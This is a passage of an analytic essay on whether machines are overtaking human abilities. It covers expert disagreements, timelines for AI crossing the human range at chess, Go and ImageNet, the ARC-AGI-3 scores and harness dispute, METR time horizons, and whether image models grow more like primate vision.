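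His conclusion goes further than his premise. Different hardware may run the same computation more slowly or faster. An ordinary laptop can run games written for a 1980s console at full speed, although its chips are different. Nobody knows whether other hardware could run a brain's computation at full speed too. The nine months also leave out about twenty years of upbringing, which parents and teachers have to repeat for each child, whereas engineers can copy a trained machine.

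Kelly's argument is about the cost of imitating human thought. A machine that only has to do a job well can ignore how we do it, as chess programs have. Kelly expects machines to exceed us in many dimensions while thinking differently. If he is right about cost, we have good reason to expect machines to keep thinking differently from us, but very little reason to expect them to remain less capable.

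The human body may be a more important difference. Kelly says that we think with our whole bodies, including the nervous system of the gut. In interviews that Undark magazine published in September 2026, Mitchell doubted that cognitive skills can be separated from physical ones. If Mitchell is right, that is a problem for tests that leave out movement and touch, such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues.

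Goldfeder and colleagues describe a test proposed by Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, in which a machine has to go into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. It might have to guess which cupboard holds the cups, work out how to use an unfamiliar coffee machine by pressing buttons, and notice from the kettle's weight that it is empty. It isn't obvious which of these steps are mental and which are physical.

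But engineers can give a machine a body. If intelligence depends on acting in the world, machines will need robots and a lot of practice, which would make progress slower and more expensive but not impossible. To show that machines can't learn a skill, someone would have to show that it needs a *human* body. A cook needs a tongue to season soup by taste, for example, but a robot with good chemical sensors might season it just as well.

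### Adapting to an unfamiliar world

Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, suggests that another human strength is the ability to adapt when the world frustrates us, which the most advanced language models still lack. On a panel described in the Harvard Gazette's *Is there a philosopher in the house?* (2026), he attributed this ability to what the philosopher Martin Heidegger called "thrownness", the experience of finding oneself in a world that was already there. Chess is easier for machines because it is a closed world with fixed rules.

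Jackson Kernion, who leads the human feedback program at the AI company Anthropic, disagreed that people are so special, saying that the human mind is not different in kind from a reptile's or a monkey's. But he agreed that today's models are very unlike us in one respect. A person carries experience from one moment to the next, whereas a language model starts each conversation with only the background knowledge from its training. He thought AI would need a longer memory before it could outmatch us.

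LeCun also considers adaptation central to intelligence. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he says that real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training, and that current language models therefore aren't intelligent. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on Gemini, is more positive about language models but agrees that they still can't learn from experience.

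These claims are about current systems, and they don't all support the same prediction about the future. Archer treats adaptation as distinctively human. LeCun is working on other designs to achieve it in machines, and SAI is by definition an intelligence that adapts well enough to outperform us. So LeCun, though one of the best-known critics of today's models, doesn't support the view that adaptation will always be a human strength.

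### Whether language models think at all

In the Undark interviews, Bender made the stronger claim that language models don't think. In her view, the models, unlike people, don't attach meaning to words. Her claim conflicts with the idea that machines are catching up, and also with Kelly's position, because models that don't think aren't an alien kind of intelligence either.

Downes (2026), in *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?*, complains that the experts Undark interviewed say how people and machines differ but not what makes them differ. He suspects that nobody knows how people attach meaning to words. He thinks human and machine intelligence are fundamentally the same, apart from limited differences due to what they are made of. He gives no more evidence for this than he finds in the interviews, but his question is a good one, because we can't check whether a machine does something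 equivalent until we can explain how people attach meaning to words.

The essay *climbing mountains we cannot name* offers some evidence against flatly denying that AI models reason or have minds. Models can read a chain of messages that could not have been in their training data and make passable, if not always accurate, inferences about what the people involved are thinking. Researchers who study the models' internal activity have also found patterns that seem to correspond to particular concepts. The essay acknowledges that this evidence isn't proof.

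Mitchell is more cautious than Bender. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she says that models may appear to understand language without understanding it as people do. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus raise a similar concern in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They reject claims that general intelligence has already arrived, arguing that good results on fixed sets of test questions don't establish the flexibility in unfamiliar situations that the term originally meant.

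Aaronson treated whether machines think and whether they surpass us as separate questions, but how a system gets its answers can affect how well it performs when conditions change. Mitchell treats Clever Hans, a horse mentioned in Quanta Magazine that seemed to do mathematics in the early 1900s, as a cautionary tale. Hans tapped out correct answers by watching for small, unintended signals from the questioner, and he was usually wrong when the questioner didn't know the answer. Mitchell thinks we lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. She wants researchers to adapt the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, because they can't explain their answers either.

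## Do machine skills reach the human level together or one at a time?

Machines mastered chess, image classification and Go in different years. In 2020 AI Impacts estimated how long machines took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best people. Chess took about 49 years, Go more than 30 and image classification three. The estimates depend on what counts as beginner level and as the best human level, which is harder to decide for some tasks.

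### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the best human. The period starts in 1957, when a program was rated about 800, roughly the level of a human beginner. It ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, above the highest human rating up to 2020, Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The 1957 rating comes from a graph by Moravec that gives no source, and another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1000 by about 1950. Starting in 1950 would lengthen the period to about 56 years. Deep Blue's win in 1997 doesn't count as the end because one match can't show which player is stronger overall. Counting from 1957 to that win would give 40 years.

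The starting date for Go is even vaguer. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first program to 1968 and judges that programs were better than beginners by 1987. That judgement relies on informed guesses, because early programs rarely entered tournaments and so had no ratings. She ends the count in 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May and a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version in October. Under the usual rating formula, the new version would beat Ke Jie more than half the time if the May version could beat him in more than 11% of games. Go programs therefore took between 30 and 49 years to cross the range from beginner to top player.

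For images, the evidence about human performance is the weak part. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and an answer counts as correct if any of five guesses names the right category. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) bases its beginner level on five people, the researchers and a few friends, who tried the task without a time limit. They got between 74% and 89% right, and the median of 81%, a 19% error rate, became the beginner level. The top of the human range is the 5.1% error rate of one person, the better of two annotators who had practised the categories. A network with a 15.3% error rate passed the beginner level in 2012, and one with a 4.5% error rate passed the annotator in 2015.

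The best of the five beginners had an error rate of only 11%, so the 2012 network had not passed all of them. Nobody knows how well a talented person could do after years of practice, because people don't compete at ImageNet as they do at chess. The three years cover the gap in skill between a few novices and one practised annotator, which is probably much smaller than the gap between a chess beginner and Carlsen.

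*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a survey of five skills, treats the same 5.1% error rate as average human performance. It defines beginner level as twice that rate and superhuman as half of it, and by those definitions machines crossed the range from beginner to superhuman between 2013 and 2017. It also notes that about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so a lead of half a percentage point over the annotator may mean little.

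The survey also covers poker. The program Loki played limit Texas hold 'em better than the average person in 1997, and Cepheus became unbeatable at it 18 years later, in 2015. But an unbeatable player may be well beyond the best human. Polaris, a program from 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals, which would shorten the gap to about ten years.

| Task | Start of the human range | End of the human range | Years |
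|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (AI Impacts) | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Go (Grace) | 1987 or earlier | 2017 | 30 or more |
| Limit poker (*AI Performance on Human Tasks*) | 1997 (above average) | 2015 | 18 |
| ImageNet (AI Impacts) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |
| ImageNet (*AI Performance on Human Tasks*) | 2013 | 2017 | 4 |

Machines kept improving at chess while they were catching up at Go, which fits the overtaking argument. In 2017, the year machines passed the best Go players, AlphaZero had a chess rating of just under 3500, about 600 points above Carlsen's highest. A player rated 600 points below an opponent should score about 3 points in 100 games. Human and computer ratings come from different pools of players, but the gap is too big for that to matter much.

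The table leaves out skills in which machines got stuck, because researchers can time a crossing only after it has finished.

### Whether the human range is narrow

Machines improved slowly at chess and Go for decades, which is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's picture of AI as a train that passes the village idiot and, moments later, the physicist Ed Witten. The usual argument for his picture is that all human brains are built in nearly the same way, so the range from the least to the most intelligent person must be a thin band among all possible minds, and improving machines should cross it almost at once.

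Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, sets out this argument to reject it. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which go hundreds of miles an hour while others barely crawl because their fuel tanks are broken. Fixing a tank takes an afternoon, but someone who has just built a first car that can crawl may need two more centuries of engineering to build a fast one. Likewise, the cleverest people may have brains with fewer faults rather than better designs. If so, the similarity of human brains is weak evidence of how hard it is to design a better mind.

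She also gives an evolutionary reason to expect wide differences in ability between people. Harmful mutations keep appearing, and natural selection keeps removing them. The balance between the two would produce a spread of ability however hard intelligence was to design, so we can't infer that difficulty from the spread.

A commenter asked whether computers might quickly become better versions of one design, as a car does when its broken tank is repaired. Grace replied that the best AI is by definition the best that anyone has managed to build, and that it would be strange if engineers had a good design but only broken copies of it. That reply was reasonable in 2015, when most systems did one job. It is weaker now that engineers can greatly change a model's results by letting it reason for longer or remember more, as tests of GPT-6 Astra show.

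### Puzzles that people find easy

The ARC-AGI tests directly target tasks that people still do better than machines. Their designers, now at the ARC Prize Foundation, choose puzzles that need little knowledge and are easy for people but hard for machines. In the first two versions, the solver sees examples of inputs and their outputs, works out the rule and applies it to a new input.

People can solve all of these puzzles, though any one person may not be able to. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people took the private test for the first version, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every puzzle. For the second version, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle and at least two solved it, so a puzzle could have qualified even if eight out of ten people failed it.

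In February 2025 Newman called the first version something of an exception among measurable tasks, because people could still beat machines at it. OpenAI's o3 model reportedly solved 92% of the public puzzles, but at about $2,900 each, while he usually saw the key idea within ten seconds. Later that year, ARC Prize (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37.6% of the second version for $2.20 a puzzle. Another company's system, built around a Google model, solved 54% for $30 a puzzle. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

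ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. People with no preparation solved every game, while The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later recorded a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5.

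GPT-5.6 Sol then raised the record to 7.8%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, found it striking that a model able to work on open mathematical problems did so badly at games most people could beat fairly easily. He also pointed out that its score was almost 20 times its predecessor's, and projected that models would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

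These scores measure how many actions a machine needs compared with a person, not the percentage of games solved. For each level, the organizers divide the person's number of actions by the machine's and square the result. If a person takes 10 actions and the machine takes 20, the machine scores 25% for that level. The score is capped at 100%, even if the machine takes fewer actions than the person. The organizers also planned to limit machines to five times as many actions as people, and a machine that finished a level right at that limit would still score 4%. The early scores of under 1% therefore suggest that the models failed most levels rather than completing them slowly.

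Most people would also score below 100% by this formula. According to The Decoder, the person used for comparison is the second-best of ten first-time players. Someone who needed 40% more actions than that player on every level would score 51%. To score above 90%, a person could use at most about 5% more actions than that player, although Alberto wrote that people reliably score that high. Machines could therefore outscore the typical person well before they reached 100%.

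### The disputed 99.9%

Astra has a second score of 99.9% from the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores, which differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. In the other, called the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and the software condenses long histories to fit the model's context window.

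OpenAI complained about the standard harness in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. With those settings, its overall score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, who created the tests, replied that general settings available to all of a company's customers are fair, but that software written for this test or containing knowledge of its format is not.

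His distinction matters because a tailor-made harness can contain much of the answer. In earlier testing with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-written harness scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's writers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

When Astra launched, many people compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this mistake. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

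The standard harness is right for tracking progress since March, because every model faced the same conditions. But the adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. People remember what they were thinking before their last move, and they would probably play worse if they had to rely on notes. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

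The results also bear on Grace's example of the rocket cars. In the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning, 17.5% with a little, and 62.7% at the maximum setting. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. So one model covered most of the scale without any change to its design, which looks more like mending a fuel tank than like two centuries of engineering. But it took years of engineering to build a model that could respond this way to changes in its harness and the amount of reasoning.

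Astra cost more per game than people did. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they tried and $5 more if they finished it, or roughly $18 for a finished game. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. Even if that run had covered all 135 games, each would have cost about $139, nearly eight times as much as a person. Astra therefore didn't meet the standard that Grace and AI Impacts proposed, which also requires a machine to be as cheap as a person.

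### What success at the games shows

Before the launch, ARC Prize predicted in writing that machines would need many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games, because they would have to explore more. The prediction was wrong for the leading models, which tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules. This is better evidence that a niche closed than another case of relabelling would be, because the designers had looked for a lasting human advantage and said in advance where they thought it was.

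But a model can get better at this type of game without getting better at unfamiliar problems in general. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Witness is a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In a puzzle built from common game rules, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

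Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, so it could have trained the model on such games without seeing the test itself, though nobody outside the company knows what data it used. The same may have been possible for Astra.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world, and it is already considering harder kinds of test. Machines score low on each new version at first because the designers choose tasks that machines still do badly. A low first score therefore shows that people still do better at some tasks, but not how much of human ability those tasks represent. The time machines take to catch up is more informative, and for ARC-AGI-3 it was about six months.

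### How uneven the skills are

A profile of many skills shows unevenness better than any single test. GPT-5, for instance, scored 57% overall on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues but zero for long-term memory. The total alone doesn't show that gap, because a machine that scored 57% on every ability would get the same total.

Newer models are uneven too, and an upgrade can make some skills worse. TNW reported that Astra scored 61 at launch on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's overall index, the same as the model it replaced. Yet its ARC-AGI-3 score in the standard harness had risen eightfold. Astra improved at long office tasks and made far fewer false claims on a knowledge test, but it got worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Chess programs keep improving at what they have already mastered, as the overtaking argument assumes machines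 do, but a general model can get worse at one skill while improving at another.

In late October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead on a newer version of the index, with 59 points. It came first in only four of the index's nine tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). It also had the best result on a test of factual recall that penalizes invented answers, but its score was only 54 on a scale from −100 to +100.

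Machines might still have what psychologists call a general factor. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the general factor is the single number for each person that best accounts for this pattern. If models had a strong general factor, they would rank in much the same order on every test.

The leading models rank differently on different tests. In figures from Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race* (October 2026), Grok 4.7 came last of five models on the Vals Index, which covers tasks from finance, law, coding and other work, but tied for first with two of the others on a test of repairing security flaws. These models are all close to the frontier, though, so small differences in training can easily change their order. A comparison that included models from 2019 would show a much stronger general factor, meaning a tendency for models that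 do better on one test to do better on others, because today's models are better at almost everything.

Even if a single general factor explained all the differences between models' scores, their skills could reach the human level at different times. Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 60 in translation and 5, 10 and 15 in carpentry, while a typical person scores 50 in each. One number for each model predicts both of its scores, yet the best model is above the typical person in translation and far below in carpentry. A general factor describes how models differ from one another, so finding out which skills have reached the human level requires comparing models with people.

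### Reliability and the length of tasks

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times human experts on a range of mostly software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. A model has a two-hour horizon if it succeeds in half of its attempts at tasks that take experts two hours, however quickly the model itself works.

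*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) gives the formula behind this measure. The chance that a model with horizon *h* completes a task of length *t* is σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)). The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so a model has a 50% chance of completing a task as long as its horizon. β, estimated separately for each model, sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

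The same formula gives the 80% horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. At that length, the expression inside σ equals the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a sixteenth if β is 0.5. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that is four hours if β is 1 and one hour if β is 0.5.

This matters for niches because a company may not be able to use a worker who fails half the time. If β stays the same as models improve, the two horizons grow at the same rate. What models can do reliably then always lags behind what they can do half the time, but it is still catching up with what people can do. Neither horizon measures how often people would fail at the same tasks, so the horizons alone can't show that people are more reliable.

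### Whether growth is levelling off

The original METR study found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that the data fit a sigmoid at least as well as steady doubling. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens towards a ceiling.

Exponential and sigmoid growth are hard to tell apart early on. A quantity that doubles at every step goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 100 might go 1, 2, 3.9, 7.5, 13.9, 24.4, 39.3. Someone who had seen only the first four values, with a little measurement error, couldn't tell which sequence they came from.

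They fitted a sigmoid to METR's 15 leading models, and its fastest growth came in June 2025. If the sigmoid is right, progress should already have begun to slow. Its average squared error was less than a tenth of the error for METR's curve, but they concede that the comparison isn't fair. They chose their curve to minimize that error, while METR minimized errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives the small early models as much influence as the large recent ones. They also tested both curves on the data used to fit them.

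The same researchers proposed a second model that explains why growth might slow. It multiplies an AI system's basic ability by a factor for its skill at step-by-step reasoning, and each part follows its own S-shaped curve (sigmoid). Growth in basic ability slows first, but reasoning then improves fast enough to keep the total growing. They prove that a product of several such curves, spaced evenly in time, keeps growing rapidly until the last one flattens. They estimate that growth in basic ability peaked in November 2024 and that growth in reasoning would peak in June 2026. After that, progress would level off unless someone made another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

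Later measurements contradict the single sigmoid. A sigmoid rises fastest halfway to its ceiling, so horizons could at most have doubled after June 2025. METR's January 2026 table lists a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. Even if models had already reached that level in June, the ceiling would be about seven hours. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, and it considers values above 16 hours unreliable, but these problems seem too small to explain a result more than twice that ceiling.

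The two-part model is harder to judge. Its forecast stays close to METR's until July 2026 and flattens only afterwards, so the spring results can't refute the predicted levelling-off. Refuting it would take measurements of later models on longer tasks than METR now has. Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 came after the predicted turning point, but it is one result on a different scale, and a score capped at 100% would eventually have to flatten even if ability kept growing.

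Ge and colleagues say that growth could plausibly level off, but accept that it may continue exponentially. Their basic point holds even though the first curve failed. A smooth trend may be the sum of separate inventions, and anyone who extends it assumes that new ones will keep arriving.

### The niches that remain in late 2026

Physical work is the clearest area in which people still outperform machines. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* rated machines below people at dexterity except in specific tasks, though its evidence is several years old. Newer models do well on questions about the physical world, and Google reported that its Gemini 4 Argon scored 87% on a test of this kind, according to Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). But a model that can correctly answer where a robot should grip a cup may not be able to make the robot pick it up. This lag in physical skills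 fits Moravec's paradox.

It is less certain that people are still better than machines at office computer work, such as filling in forms and moving between programs. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.1 Terra, released on 26 October, does such tasks more than three times as fast as Astra. That compares two machines, so it doesn't show whether people are still better.

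The Vals Index has the same limitation. The best model in October, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 68.9%, but without a score for experts on the same tasks, we can't tell how much of the remaining 31.1% they would get right. AI failed nearly all of the remote freelance projects in earlier tests, which is clearer evidence that humans lead, at least in completing whole jobs.

Newman's list of things that machines couldn't do in early 2025 also includes learning on the job, managing a large project and making some kinds of judgement calls. This fits his view that people's remaining advantages are increasingly hard to measure. Machines have since closed the gap on his one objective counterexample, the first ARC-AGI test, as he predicted they might.

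Some of this pattern could come from how we learn that machines have matched people at a skill. Suppose 50 skills are easy to measure and 50 are hard to measure, and machines have matched people in 40 of each. Tests would reveal only the 40 matches among the easily measured skills. If people count every skill as a niche until a test shows otherwise, they will list 60 niches, 50 of them hard to measure, even though machines have done equally well in both groups.

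Machines may also really lag at such tasks, as Newman suspected, since engineers can reward a program for winning at Go much more easily than for bringing up a child well. But measurability can't explain every gap. People are still better than robots at clearing a table without breaking a plate, even though anyone can check whether a robot has done it.

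## Do image models grow more like primate vision as they improve?

Of the tasks in the last section, machines crossed the measured human range fastest in image classification, in about three years. Image models are therefore a good case for studying what happens to a machine's way of doing a task once it performs as well as people do. Monkeys and people recognize objects with similar parts of the brain, so researchers can compare improving networks with a monkey's neurons as well as with human behaviour.

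### Predicting a monkey's neurons

Most of these comparisons involve the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognizing objects. Researchers show a monkey a set of pictures and record how strongly neurons in its IT cortex respond to each one. They then give the same pictures to a network and record the activity of its units. For each neuron, they fit a weighted sum of the units' activity to the neuron's responses to some of the pictures, then use that sum to predict its responses to the rest.

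Suppose a neuron's responses to the first pictures best fit the formula of twice unit A's activity plus unit B's. If a new picture produces activity of 3 in A and 4 in B, the predicted response is 10. A network has high neural alignment if such predictions are accurate. Researchers test them on new pictures because, with thousands of units to combine, a formula could fit the first set by luck. Neurons also respond a little differently each time the monkey sees the same picture. No model can predict that variation, so researchers often report how much of the explainable variation a network predicts.

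Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded from 168 sites in monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex while the animals saw 5,760 pictures of cars, faces, chairs and other objects on unrelated backgrounds. They tested almost 6,000 small networks on the same pictures. Networks that categorized the objects better also predicted the neurons' responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among those tuned for categorization. The best networks tuned for categorization predicted the responses as well as networks tuned to predict them.

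They then built a larger network that matched people at the task. It captured 48.5% of the explainable variation in the neurons, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model they tested. A hypothetical model given the category of every picture did worse, so the network had captured something about IT cortex beyond the categories. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared 37 models with human and monkey IT cortex and also found that the models that performed better were more similar to it.

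These results fit Cao and Yamins's argument that hard tasks have few good solutions. They also raised the hope that engineers would keep improving models of the brain just by making networks more accurate.

### The reversal near 70% accuracy

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that image models no longer grow more like primate vision as they improve. Their evidence comes from two datasets of recordings from monkeys and a third that shows which parts of a picture people find useful.

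The first dataset comes from Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that uses the same recordings as Yamins and colleagues but includes much newer networks. Neural alignment rose with accuracy on ImageNet until networks reached about 70%, when they explained about half of the variation in the neurons. Among more accurate networks, alignment fell. (These accuracy figures count only a network's first guess, so they are lower than the five-guess scores in the last section.)

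For the second dataset, monkeys looked at different points in the same picture, which produced a map of the parts that excited each neuron. Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of networks from a public library covering a decade of designs. They measured accuracy on a corrected version of ImageNet that allows for several objects in one picture. Five people had taken the same test. About 30% of the networks, 111 in all, scored within the human range, and four scored above it. Alignment again rose with accuracy up to a point and then fell. EVA-02, a superhuman network from 2023, matched IT cortex no better than MobileNetV3, a compact network from 2019.

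They also looked for features of the networks that might explain the change. Below the turning point, networks that were more accurate or trained on more data tended to have higher alignment. Above it, alignment didn't depend on the number of layers, the variety of training data or the type of network.

The comparison with MobileNetV3 shows that networks can improve in performance for four years without coming to work more like the brain, but it doesn't by itself show a decline. The trend lines also call for some caution, because they follow the best-aligned networks at each level of accuracy. One network must have the highest alignment, and every more accurate network must then have lower alignment, so a line through the top scores would fall after that point even if accuracy and alignment were unrelated. The evidence that the earlier rise has ended is therefore stronger than the evidence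 for a fall. Linsley and colleagues are fairly careful about this, writing that alignment is "now plateauing—and in some cases worsening".

An earlier study by Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, describes the second set of recordings in more detail. They tested 135 networks and found that the more accurate ones tended to predict the neurons worse. But each of the two monkeys saw only 14 pictures, and all 95 neurons came from areas the researchers had located by their response to faces. The neurons also responded to other objects, but the recordings cover only a small sample of what a monkey can recognize. The Brain-Score recordings, which used thousands of pictures, partly make up for this.

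### What people and networks look at

The third dataset comes from ClickMe, an online game. A player marks the parts of a picture that seem most useful for recognizing the object in it. Those parts appear on a blank canvas, and a network names the object as quickly as it can. Using the results of many games, the researchers have mapped how likely players are to mark each point in 196,499 ImageNet pictures.

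Researchers get a similar map from a network by calculating how much its answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared the human maps with those of 84 networks. It scaled the results so that 100% means a network agrees with people as closely as two groups of people agree with each other.

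People mostly chose parts of animals' faces and the useful parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel. The closest network, DenseNet121, was only 38% aligned with people's choices. The most accurate, a ConvNeXt that labelled 85.8% of the pictures correctly, was 22% aligned, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Half of the networks were no more aligned with people than a single average of all the human maps, which mostly highlights the middle of the picture, whatever the picture shows.

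Linsley and colleagues also found a turning point in the ClickMe comparison. The best-matching network had been trained on images altered to fool it, and its maps captured about half of the variation in the human maps. More accurate networks matched people much less well. They relied more on background textures, overall image statistics and printed labels, and some also used watermarks.

A network can get the right answer for a bad reason. If one agency supplied most of the lighthouse photographs in a training set, a network could learn to identify lighthouses by the agency's watermark. Fel and colleagues think such shortcuts are at least as likely as superhuman vision to explain the latest gains on ImageNet, since many of its labels are wrong or doubtful.

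The 2023 recordings from monkeys' neurons support the same conclusion. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things that usually appear near faces. But Linsley and colleagues found that the units that best fitted these neurons in the most accurate networks responded strongly to the background.

Players in ClickMe choose what they *think* is important, which may not be what their visual system uses. To check this, Fel and colleagues showed 199 people pictures with between 1% and 100% of the important parts visible against a background of noise. People had about half a second to decide whether each picture contained an animal. The researchers gave the networks the same test and compared how quickly accuracy improved as more of the picture became visible. Again, the networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be less like people.

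### Whether the mistakes become more human

In some other tests, networks did become more like people as they improved. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate networks agree more often with human decisions about objects, and not only because they make fewer mistakes. Linsley and colleagues cite work by Geirhos and colleagues from 2020 and 2021 in which the networks' pattern of errors had also come to resemble ours.

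Researchers usually compare errors with error consistency, the measure from the first section. *LAION-C* (2025), a test that uses unfamiliar kinds of picture, gives the formula as κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is how often two viewers are both right or both wrong, and *p*ₑ is how often that would happen by chance. In the first section's example, two systems would match on 82% of the pictures by chance. If they matched on 91%, κ would be 0.09 divided by 0.18, or 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that they get exactly the same pictures wrong.

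On that test, the networks' error consistency with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, so they share more mistakes with us than chance would produce but also make many of their own. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared people and networks on distorted pictures and found that people's errors matched other people's more consistently than they matched almost any network's. Distortions also affected the networks' accuracy much more unevenly than people's, which suggests the networks relied on different features.

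Error consistency (κ) is hard to interpret for very accurate models. Suppose a person is right on 80% of the pictures and a network is right on all of them. They match on 80%, exactly what chance predicts, so κ is zero. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a network's score must approach zero as its accuracy on such pictures approaches 100%. A network that makes no mistakes can't share ours, so a low score for a nearly perfect network may reflect only its high accuracy.

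Scene descriptions can reveal errors that a single label would not. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares a decade of models that describe pictures in words. In the newest ones, which are large language models that also accept images, the errors that still stood out involved which parts of the picture the models used. The paper suggests that these models sometimes rely on different parts of a scene than people do, even when they recognize the objects in it.

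### Levelling off instead of falling

The networks on a public leaderboard differ in size, design and training all at once, so it is hard to tell why their scores differ. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks so that they could vary these factors separately. They compared each network with recordings from four areas of the visual system, including IT cortex, and compared its mistakes, such as which objects it tended to confuse, with those of primates.

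Gokce and Schrimpf's fitted curves give a neural score of 0.48 − 0.55*C*^(−0.16) and a behaviour score of 1 − 1.4*C*^(−0.06), where *C* is the computing used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. When *C* is a million, the neural score is about 0.42 and the behaviour score about 0.39. With a thousand times as much computing, the neural score rises only to 0.46, while the behaviour score reaches 0.60. As *C* grows further, the curves approach limits of 0.48 for the neural score and 1 for the behaviour score. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold far beyond the networks they tested.

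Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau in neural alignment where Linsley and colleagues report a decline. The two results may be compatible, because Gokce and Schrimpf didn't test EVA-02 or the other networks that beat people at ImageNet, so they can't rule out a decline among the most accurate networks. They also found that as networks grow, their mistakes can become more like a primate's while their internal activity gets no closer to that of a primate's brain.

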